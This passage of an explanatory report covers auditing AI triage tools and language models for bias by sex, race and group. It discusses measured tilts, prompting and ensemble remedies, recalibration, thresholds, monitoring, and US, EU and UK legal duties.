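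The table shows each model's chance-corrected agreement with the hospital's nurses and its net tilt, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios. Net tilt is the percentage of all pairs in which the model rated the woman's version as less urgent than the man's, minus the percentage in which it rated the man's version as less urgent.

| Model | Agreement: ordinary, fairness, step-by-step | Net tilt: ordinary, fairness, step-by-step |
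|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.36 | 4.4, 4.1, 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60, 0.60, 0.01 | 1.7, 0.6, 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46, 0.42, 0.27 | 0.5, −4.2, −3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50, 0.43, 0.37 | −0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44, 0.37, −0.02 | −1.8, −1.0, −3.4 |

The fairness instruction worked well only for Gemini, where it removed about two thirds of the tilt without reducing agreement. It barely affected DeepSeek, which had the largest tilt against women. In GPT-4.1-Nano, it created a tilt against men about as large as DeepSeek's tilt against women.

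The instruction also raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender. Mistral's extra flips went in both directions almost equally, so its answers more likely became less stable in general. Running identical texts with the new prompt would have shown which explanation was right.

The step-by-step prompt lowered agreement with the nurses in all five models. DeepSeek's results also show why an auditor should not rely on the ratio of flips alone. Its ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but the net disadvantage to women nearly doubled because the model flipped in 57.5% of pairs instead of 12.0%.

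Gemini's tilt disappeared because the model put 93% of patients at level 1, which makes its triage useless. The researchers suggest that listing risk factors led the models to treat each one as a reason for more urgency. Such a result could also occur if the software that extracts the triage level picks up the wrong number from a longer answer. A hospital that sees it should read some of the full answers before attributing it to the model's reasoning.

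Longer reasoning did better in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, who raised the models' built-in reasoning setting instead of prescribing steps. This reduced the effect of judgmental wording but did not eliminate it, and it helped less when a note contained many such phrases. In the cirrhosis case, the benefit nearly vanished when the note contained the most phrases. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show that one way of eliciting reasoning is always better. Their differing results mean that a hospital has to test the exact prompt and model together.

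### Showing a team of models several versions of the patient

Wang and colleagues tried to stop their teams of five models from rating Black versions of a case as more urgent than White versions. Instructing the model that wrote the final decision to be fair changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of an ESI level and did not consistently reduce it. Deleting race from that model's input had equally little effect, because the other models had already seen the patient's race and their ratings reflected it.

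Warning every model about stereotypes and telling it to set them aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and communication pattern. For Phi-4, the average gap grew from 0.033 to 0.078. The warning may have strengthened the models' existing tendency to rate one group as more urgent.

The researchers then gave each of the five models a different description of the same patient. Four descriptions identified the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth didn't mention race. After two rounds in which every model received all the others' answers, the gap between the models given the Black and White descriptions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' final decisions. The method was unreliable when the models worked in a chain and each received only the previous model's answer. For Mistral, the gap in the chain grew from 0.053 to 0.138.

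The 94% figure describes disagreement within the team, not a change in patients' care. The final decision could not depend on the patient's stated race anyway, because the team received the same five versions whatever that race was. Removing race from the text given to every model has the same effect. When Wang and colleagues tested this, the average error stayed within 0.04 ESI levels of the ordinary teams' average.

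They argue that the ensemble would still be useful when a note contains indirect clues to race. But all five versions would contain the same clues, so it is unclear why the discussion would cancel their effect. The ensembles were also still inaccurate, rating 36% to 54% of the 60 cases with a recorded triage level as less urgent than the hospital had. A hospital should try deleting race first and then look for the causes of the remaining errors.

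### What is lost by removing age or sex

Deleting race or a name from a triage note usually removes little medical information, but deleting age or sex can remove a lot. Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of women and men with the same abdominal symptoms, 12% of the women and 4% of the men need urgent care, and the hospital flags anyone with a risk above 10%. A tool that receives the patient's sex flags all the women. Without that information, the tool gives everyone the average risk of 8% and flags nobody, so it treats both sexes alike but misses every woman who needs urgent care.

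When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender together, agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, by amounts ranging from 0.01 for Gemini to 0.23 for Nemotron. Because all three were removed at once, it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from losing the patient's age.

Ive and colleagues recommend that developers preserve differences that come from biology, reduce those that come from circumstances such as how often patients visit or which clinic writes the note, and correct those that come from faulty diagnosis. A single gap can have all three causes. If a model underrates chest pain in women, a hospital can keep the patient's sex in the record and add carefully labeled cases of heart attacks in women to the training data, then check whether the model still recognizes conditions that do differ by sex.

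### Recalibrating the scores

If a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk in one group and a 20% risk in another, the hospital can correct the scores without retraining the model. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent cases with known outcomes:

log-odds of the new score = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the old score

Logistic recalibration adjusts an intercept, *a*, which raises or lowers all the scores, and a slope, *b*, which spreads them out or draws them together. The simpler "recalibration in the large" adjusts only *a*. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) compared the two methods at a large New York health system. Logistic recalibration worked better, improving calibration overall and across patient groups.

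For the group whose score of 0.10 really means a 20% probability, the odds should be 2.25 times as high as the score implies. If the same correction fits all of that group's scores, an old score of 0.047 becomes 0.10, so a shared threshold of 0.10 on the corrected scores flags the same patients as a threshold of 0.047 on the old ones. Recalibrating one group separately is therefore a way of changing its threshold, with the advantage that the new scores have a clear meaning.

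In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, recalibration eliminated the 15-point gap in missed cases between Black and White patients with little change in the groups' other error rates. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, because the classifier read real clinical notes and the gap was large.

As long as *b* is positive, the method cannot change the order in which the model ranks patients within a group, so it will not help if the model does not separate that group's urgent messages from the rest. It also fits the scores to whatever labels the hospital uses, including wrong ones. The correction can also become outdated. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* reports that its classifier needed recalibration after the prevalence of substance misuse changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

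Correcting scores by race and then by sex may still leave them wrong for Black women. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted an algorithm that recalibrates predictions for groups defined by several characteristics at once, and applied it to two established risk calculators, one for heart disease and one for fractures. Text classifiers also need to be checked for errors in these combined groups, but a small hospital may have too few urgent cases in each group to fit a reliable correction.

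### Lowering the threshold

A threshold is easier to change than a model, and the effects are easy to count. Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent:

| Threshold | Urgent messages caught in A | Urgent messages caught in B | False alarms in A | False alarms in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 for both | 85 | 70 | 115 | 95 |
| 0.10 for both | 94 | 85 | 166 | 180 |
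| 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B | 85 | 85 | 115 | 180 |
| 0.35 for A, 0.20 for B | 70 | 70 | 75 | 95 |

Lowering the shared threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 catches 24 more urgent messages, 9 in group A and 15 in group B, and narrows the gap between the groups from 15 percentage points to 9. Staff also have to read 136 more false alarms, nearly six for each additional urgent message. The lower threshold is worthwhile if missing an urgent message is at least six times as harmful as a false alarm and staff have time to read the extra messages.

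If staff don't have time to review the extra flagged messages, all patients could face delays. The hospital should therefore measure how long urgent messages wait after the change, as well as how many the tool flags.

Using a threshold of 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B closes the gap, but it treats messages with the same score differently. Group A has 60 messages between the two thresholds, 9 of them urgent, and group B has 100, 15 of them urgent. The risk is 15% in both groups, yet only group B's messages go to the top of the queue. Compared with using 0.10 for everyone, this catches no more urgent messages in group B and misses 9 more in group A, but staff read 51 fewer false alarms.

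### Should each group have its own threshold?

Separate thresholds are easiest to defend when equal scores do not mean equal risk. If group B's messages with a score of 0.10 are as likely to be urgent as group A's with a score of 0.20, setting the thresholds at those scores applies the same standard to both groups. A hospital that cannot retrain a tool it bought may still be able to change what happens at each score.

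If a miss does more harm in one group, a lower threshold for that group can also be reasonable, because the threshold in the earlier formula falls as the harm from a miss rises. For example, patients without transport or a regular doctor may have less chance of getting help when a message goes unanswered.

There is some evidence that such adjustments reduce disparities. Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, applied a method that adjusts decisions to bring groups' error rates closer together. The method meaningfully reduced racial disparities, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*. The study used data from a national survey rather than clinical text, so it does not show how well the method would work in triage.

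The main objection to setting different thresholds for different groups is that two patients with the same risk can receive different care because of their group. The hospital also needs to know each patient's group when the message arrives, and that information may be missing or wrong. Thresholds based on race may leave unequal errors between language or age groups, and patients who belong to several groups could fall under conflicting rules. Anti-discrimination law may also restrict the practice.

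*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) raises a related objection to building a separate model for each group. Racial and ethnic categories overlap and have no clear boundaries, so assigning each patient to one can misrepresent that person. Separate models may also encourage the false belief that a disparity reflects biology when its causes are social. Both concerns also apply to setting a separate threshold for each group, although a threshold is easier to explain and reverse than a whole model.

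Checking calibration in each group can settle much of the dispute over separate thresholds. If the same score means different risks in different groups, recalibration addresses the problem directly, although fitting a separate correction for each group also requires knowing the patient's group. If the same score means the same risk, lowering the shared threshold is usually better because it helps urgent patients in both groups. Separate thresholds are then strongly justified only if a miss is more harmful in one group, and the hospital should be able to show why.

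### Closing a gap by making care worse

The last row of the threshold table also has no gap, because the hospital raised group A's threshold until the tool missed as many urgent patients in group A as in group B. This change would look like a success in an audit that reported only the gap, even though total misses rose from 45 to 60 and nobody in group B received faster care, except perhaps because the queue was slightly shorter.

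This can happen unintentionally. When Ive and colleagues removed the low-scoring sentences and also neutralized names and pronouns, the gap at age 10 fell from 8 percentage points to 5. But the model then missed 53% of boys with anxiety, up from 28%, and 58% of girls with anxiety, up from 36%.

Requiring equal false positive rates as well can cause similar waste. In the third row of the threshold table, both groups have the same miss rate, but group B has 65 more false alarms. The hospital could equalize the false alarms by flagging 65 more harmless messages from group A at random. That would take up nurses' time without helping patients in group B.

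Some remedies help one group by taking something from another. If a clinic has ten same-day appointments, giving more of them to urgent patients in group B leaves fewer for group A. That can be fair if the patients who gain appointments need them more. The hospital should compare the number of missed patients in each group before and after the change, and reject a remedy that increases misses in one group unless a benefit elsewhere justifies the increase.

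### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital can let the tool sort clear cases and send those near the threshold to a nurse. In the threshold example, nurses who read every message with a score between 0.10 and 0.20 would read 160 more messages, 24 of them urgent. If they recognized 80% of those urgent messages, the final catch rates would be about 92% in group A and 82% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 points to about 10, because more of group B's urgent messages are in this range.

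The nurses would still not see the urgent messages that score below 0.10, 6 in group A and 15 in group B. Routing selects only uncertain classifications, so it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. The hospital should also have clinicians read a random sample of low-scoring messages from each group.

The remedy also depends on the scores accurately reflecting uncertainty. Ive and colleagues counted a prediction as uncertain if its score was between 0.4 and 0.6. Before any correction, this applied to 42% of girls and 29% of boys at age 10, so routing would have sent more girls to a clinician. Their combined edits reduced the share of uncertain predictions by 12 percentage points on average, which they present as an improvement. But accuracy hardly changed, so the models had become more confident without being right more often, and fewer of their mistakes would have reached a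 clinician.

Young and Matthews recommend that clinicians confirm every level 1 or 2 rating and that staff return to ordinary triage when the model's confidence is low. They did not test either safeguard. Confirming only the most urgent ratings would catch false alarms but miss patients whom the tool had wrongly placed at level 3 or below, so a hospital concerned about missed emergencies would also have to review some lower ratings.

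Even a careful nurse may need more information to triage a vague portal message. The system could ask the patient when the pain started or whether it is getting worse, which might help groups that send short messages more than any change to the model would. But some patients will not see the question or will be too ill to answer it. If no reply arrives within a set time, the message should go to a nurse who can phone the patient, not back to the ordinary queue.

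## Deciding on deployment, monitoring and legal duties

A hospital committee has to decide from the audit's miss rates, gaps between patient groups and confidence intervals whether the tool is good enough to use. If the committee sets limits on acceptable error after seeing the results, it can easily accept whatever the tool achieved, particularly if the hospital has already paid for it. Clinicians and patients, including patients from the groups whose cases the tool is most likely to miss, should agree on the limits in writing before the audit starts.

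### Setting limits in advance

The committee needs to limit both the miss rate in each group and the gap between groups. If it limited only the gap, it could approve a tool that missed 40% of urgent cases in every group. A 15% limit on the miss rate alone would still allow a tool to miss 2% of urgent cases in one group and 14% in another.

Converting a gap in miss rates into a number of missed messages shows the committee what it is accepting. If a group sends 400 urgent messages a year, a gap of 5 percentage points means that the tool misses 20 more of them than it would at the other groups' miss rate.

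The committee can also decide in advance what each result will lead to:

| Audit result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every group's interval lies within the limits, and no group does worse than under existing triage | Deploy, with monitoring |
| The tool meets the limits only for some kinds of message or patient | Restrict it to those, and have staff promptly read the rest |
| The tool fails for a reason the hospital can fix, such as poor translation | Rework it and retest on new cases |
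| The intervals are too wide to tell | Keep the labels hidden from staff and collect more cases |
| The tool misses more urgent patients than existing triage, and no remedy has worked | Reject it |

Restricting a tool can create inequality. If a hospital uses a classifier only for English messages and leaves Spanish ones in the ordinary queue, Spanish-speaking patients avoid its errors but wait behind every English message it moves up. The restriction is fair only if a nurse reads the Spanish messages about as quickly as the English messages the tool flags.

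### Comparing the tool with existing triage

A tool that misses a quarter of urgent patients may still improve on current triage. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index in California identified 66% of critically ill patients, so a tool that helped them identify 75% of the same patients would save lives. Comparing triage with and without the tool requires the same kinds of cases, the same reference standard and separate results for each patient group.

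Staff who open inbox messages in order of arrival eventually read all of them, but an urgent message may wait until the next day. The auditor can therefore compare the share of urgent messages that a clinician acts on within a fixed time, such as two hours, with and without the tool. This measure includes delays caused by false alarms and by staff overruling the label. The committee should also compare the tool with other uses of the same money, such as another nurse on the evening shift.

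### When every group benefits but the gap widens

Suppose a trial finds these shares of urgent messages waiting longer than two hours:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing triage | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| With the tool | 8% | 22% | 14 |
| With the tool, and a nurse who reads every very short message | 8% | 15% | 7 |

The tool reduces late responses by 12 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B. Patients in group B were 1.5 times as likely as those in group A to get a late response before the tool, and are 2.75 times as likely with it.

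The case for deploying the tool is that it would reduce delays for both groups. Without it, 80 more of every 1,000 urgent messages from group B would wait too long. Because both groups gain, deploying the tool would still be better even if the committee counted each delay in group B as twice or ten times as bad as one in group A.

Opponents therefore need a reason other than the weight they give to group B. One is that group B's gain may be due to chance. If the trial included 100 urgent messages from group B in each arrangement, the 95% interval for its improvement would run from a 4-point worsening to a 20-point gain. Another is that the groups may compete for the same care. If the tool finds more of group A's urgent patients and they fill the same-day appointments, group B's patients could get faster replies but later treatment.

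Opponents can also argue that the gap will become permanent. If group A sends 900 of every 1,000 urgent messages, the tool cuts late responses from 210 to 94. After a drop that large, the hospital may see little reason to pay for improvements that would mainly benefit group B. Patients in group B may also trust the clinic less if they learn that others get faster answers, and some may stop sending messages.

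The doubt about group B's gain is a good reason to collect more data before deciding. The worry about permanence is a better reason to attach conditions than to refuse the tool. If the nurse's extra reading is possible now, the committee should choose the arrangement in the last row, which helps group B more without harming group A. If the reading would take six months to arrange, and the hospital receives 1,000 urgent messages in that time, waiting would leave about 108 more of group A's messages and 8 more of group B's without a timely response. In that case, the committee should deploy the tool and set a date for adding the nurse, provided that the gain for group B is well established and there are enough appointments.

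### Why reviewing flagged messages cannot find missed patients

Reviewing flagged messages is the easiest kind of monitoring, because a nurse already opens them. But it measures only positive predictive value, because missed patients are all among the unflagged messages.

A tool can appear to improve while missing more urgent messages. Suppose a group sends 5,000 messages a month, 120 of them urgent. The tool flags 200, of which 100 are urgent. After a redesign of the portal, patients start writing shorter messages, and the tool flags only 100, of which 70 are urgent. The share of flags that are correct rises from 50% to 70%, but the tool now misses 50 urgent messages a month instead of 20, which raises its miss rate from 17% to 42%.

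Clinicians therefore have to review a large random sample of unflagged messages without seeing the labels. Suppose that before the redesign they read 300 of the 4,800 unflagged messages each month. If 20 of the 4,800 were urgent, about 27% of the monthly samples would contain none of them. A sample with no urgent messages is compatible with up to about 1% of unflagged messages being urgent, or 48 missed patients. The auditor can pool several months and give priority to messages followed by an emergency visit, using the weighting described for the original audit.

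Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reversed more than half of the cases it had not approved. Clinicians found these errors because they checked the patients who would have received less under the software's decisions. When software triages an inbox, the equivalent group is patients whose messages it did not flag.

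### What to monitor

Miss rates for small groups may take a year to estimate, so a hospital also needs signs that appear sooner:

| What to monitor | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group's messages that the tool flags | A sudden change in the tool or the messages | Whether the flags are right |
| Languages, message length and patient mix | Messages unlike those in the audit | Errors on familiar kinds of message |
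| Staff overrides, by group and direction | Labels that staff think are wrong | Mistakes that staff accept |
| Emergency visits and deaths after unflagged messages | The most serious misses | Patients who go to another hospital |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Patients who cannot easily complain in English |

Staff may override the tool less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. The blinded review can distinguish the two by showing whether staff still correct the same share of the tool's mistakes.

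A vendor's update can suddenly change a classifier's errors, so before switching, the hospital should run both the old and the new version on a fixed set of test cases that includes urgent ones from every group. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 urgent cases and the new one catches 184. This overall improvement could hide a doubling of group B's miss rate. If 40 of the cases come from group B and the rest from group A, the new version might catch 10 more in group A but 6 fewer in group B, raising group B's misses from 6 to 12.

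The contract should require the vendor to give notice of each update and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The hospital should not give the vendor the test cases, because training on them will make the classifier look better than it is.

### When to switch the tool off

Some events justify stopping the classifier at once, such as an unannounced model change, a failure of the translation software or a fault that drops messages from the queue. A high monthly miss rate is a less certain reason to stop, because it can occur by chance when the numbers are small.

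Suppose reviewers identify 20 urgent cases from one group each month, and the hospital plans to stop the tool if it misses 5 or more. If the true miss rate is an acceptable 10%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 4% of months, and there is a 41% chance of this happening at least once a year. If the true rate rises to 30%, the rule has a 76% chance of triggering in any given month. The rule is therefore a good trigger for an immediate investigation. The hospital can then stop the tool if the investigation finds a cause or a larger sample confirms the problem.

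In the earlier example, switching the tool off would return both groups to their old delays, so the hospital should do this only if the tool performs worse than the alternative. A partial stop is often better. If the problem affects only Spanish messages, a nurse can read those while the tool sorts the rest.

One named person on every shift needs the authority to stop the tool, and the hospital needs enough staff to work without it. A clinic that no longer employs triage nurses may be unable to switch the tool off safely.

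### What the law requires

No law in this table sets a maximum gap in error rates between patient groups:

| Law or guidance | Developers | Hospitals | Error rates by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | No direct duty, unless they receive federal health funding | Avoid discrimination through decision tools, and make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk | Not required |
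| US transparency rule for health records, until December 28, 2026 | Disclose details of predictive tools and manage their risks | No direct duty | Fairness measures, which the developer chooses |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance of January 2026 | Meet medical-device requirements unless the software qualifies for an exclusion | No direct duty | Not required, because the guidance is nonbinding |
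| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Manage risks, examine data for bias and document performance | Supervise and monitor the tool, and keep its logs | Developers document accuracy for specific groups |
| UK medical-device regulations | Show that a device is safe and works as intended, then monitor it | Few direct duties | Not expressly required |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Few direct duties | Avoid unjustified disadvantage to protected groups | Not expressly required, but hard to comply without |

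### The US rule on patient care decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal funding, which include most US hospitals. The regulation at 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) applies this prohibition to any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, so it covers both classifiers and paper triage scales.

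The regulation prohibits a hospital from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. The hospital also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The last two duties took effect on May 1, 2025.

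A tool that receives the patient's age and sex as separate fields clearly falls under the duty to identify. It is less clear whether the duty covers a classifier that reads only free text. The text may mention an interpreter or contain clues to race, but the regulation does not specify whether such text "measures" a characteristic. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, so a hospital would be unwise to exempt text classifiers from its checks.

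Although the regulation doesn't require an audit, measured error rates are strong evidence of reasonable efforts. They also create a record that the hospital knew about a gap. Some hospitals may prefer not to measure for this reason, but that would be a weak defense because they have an ongoing duty to look for risks.

The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. It can order remedies and begin the process of suspending or ending a hospital's federal funding, including when the hospital fails to provide information the office requests. But around the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's plans for enforcing the rule less clear.

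#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but it did not strike down § 92.210. The other provisions remain in force, according to a June notice (Federal Register, 2026).

A change to the regulations under a related law may matter more for audits. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, so they no longer prohibit a policy merely because it has unequal effects. HHS argues that the statute bans only intentional discrimination and that the old provisions encouraged racial balancing. It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional.

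Critics reply that intent is very hard to prove. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) made this argument against a similar Justice Department rule, noting that people could previously challenge effects such as harmful delays in treatment. Unequal classifier errors illustrate the difficulty, because they can arise from short notes or poor translation without anyone intending them.

LeadingAge, which represents providers of services for older people, notes that the HHS change is limited to Title VI. The text of 92.210 therefore stays the same. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so lawyers may now dispute whether 92.210 covers unintended racial gaps. The change does not directly affect the rules on sex, age and disability.

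The deletions also affect the choice of remedy. LeadingAge reports that one of the deleted provisions had allowed funded organizations to give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. Without that provision, a lower threshold for one racial group carries more legal risk. Better translation or a lower threshold for everyone avoids that added risk.

### US transparency rules for decision support

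Since January 2025, federally certified electronic record software has had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool it offers. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compares this "model card" to a nutrition label. The attributes include the tool's developer, funding, intended use, known risks, training data and validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists whether the tool uses demographic data or social determinants of health. The card has entries for the fairness of predictions, but the rule lets the developer choose the measure, so a hospital might not find the false negative rates it needs.

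These requirements are about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, issued a final rule, HTI-5, that ends both the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the main effective date as December 28, 2026.

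ONC argued that clinicians seldom opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, and Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument. For triage tools, this is the stronger argument, because an auditor needs a description of the training data far more than a nurse using the tool does.

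After December 28, a hospital that wants this information has to ask for it in the purchase contract. The contract should cover the 31 attributes and also require false negative and false positive rates for each group, the number of urgent cases behind each rate, and new figures with every update.

### The FDA's 2026 guidance

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. US law excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

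- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG waveform.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that suggests a triage level to a nurse and shows which symptoms led to it might meet all four criteria. Using routine vital signs as input would not usually disqualify it, because the FDA does not generally treat single measurements as a signal pattern. A classifier that reorders an inbox without giving reasons would have difficulty meeting the last criterion. The exclusion applies only to software for health professionals, so it does not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

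For triage tools, the main uncertainty is whether software for time-critical decisions counts as a device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the earlier language that automatically treated such software as a device, but left it in at least one place. The guidance also still lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as an example of a device, so developers can't assume that the exclusion covers a tool that flags possible heart attacks.

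Whether a tool is a medical device affects how much evidence the developer has to give the FDA, but it doesn't show whether the tool works equally well for different patient groups at a particular hospital.

### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. This clearly includes software that assigns triage levels in an emergency department. A classifier for routine portal messages is less certain to qualify, but it may still count as high-risk if it is a medical device.

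Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their training and test data for possible bias, and write technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. The Act comes closer than the US rules to requiring error rates by group, but it does not specifically require developers to report the false negative rate, or limit how much error rates can differ between groups. A developer could report overall accuracy for each group, which can be high even when the tool misses most of a group's emergencies.

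Hospitals will have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, assign trained people to supervise it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

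These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, hospitals that want a developer's results broken down by patient group have to negotiate for them.

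### UK device and equality law

In Great Britain, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, in which case the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and performs as intended. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Incident reports may not reveal unequal errors, because each missed patient can look like an isolated mistake until someone counts misses by group.

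The Equality Act 2010 deals with such patterns more directly. A practice can be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. A hospital can defend the practice by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the worked example, a hospital would find it harder to defend using the tool alone if a nurse could easily have read the very short messages.

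Public bodies, including National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in 2020, in a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court ruled that commercial confidentiality did not release the force from its own duty to check. An NHS hospital that accepts a vendor's assurance of fairness without testing it would be open to the same criticism.
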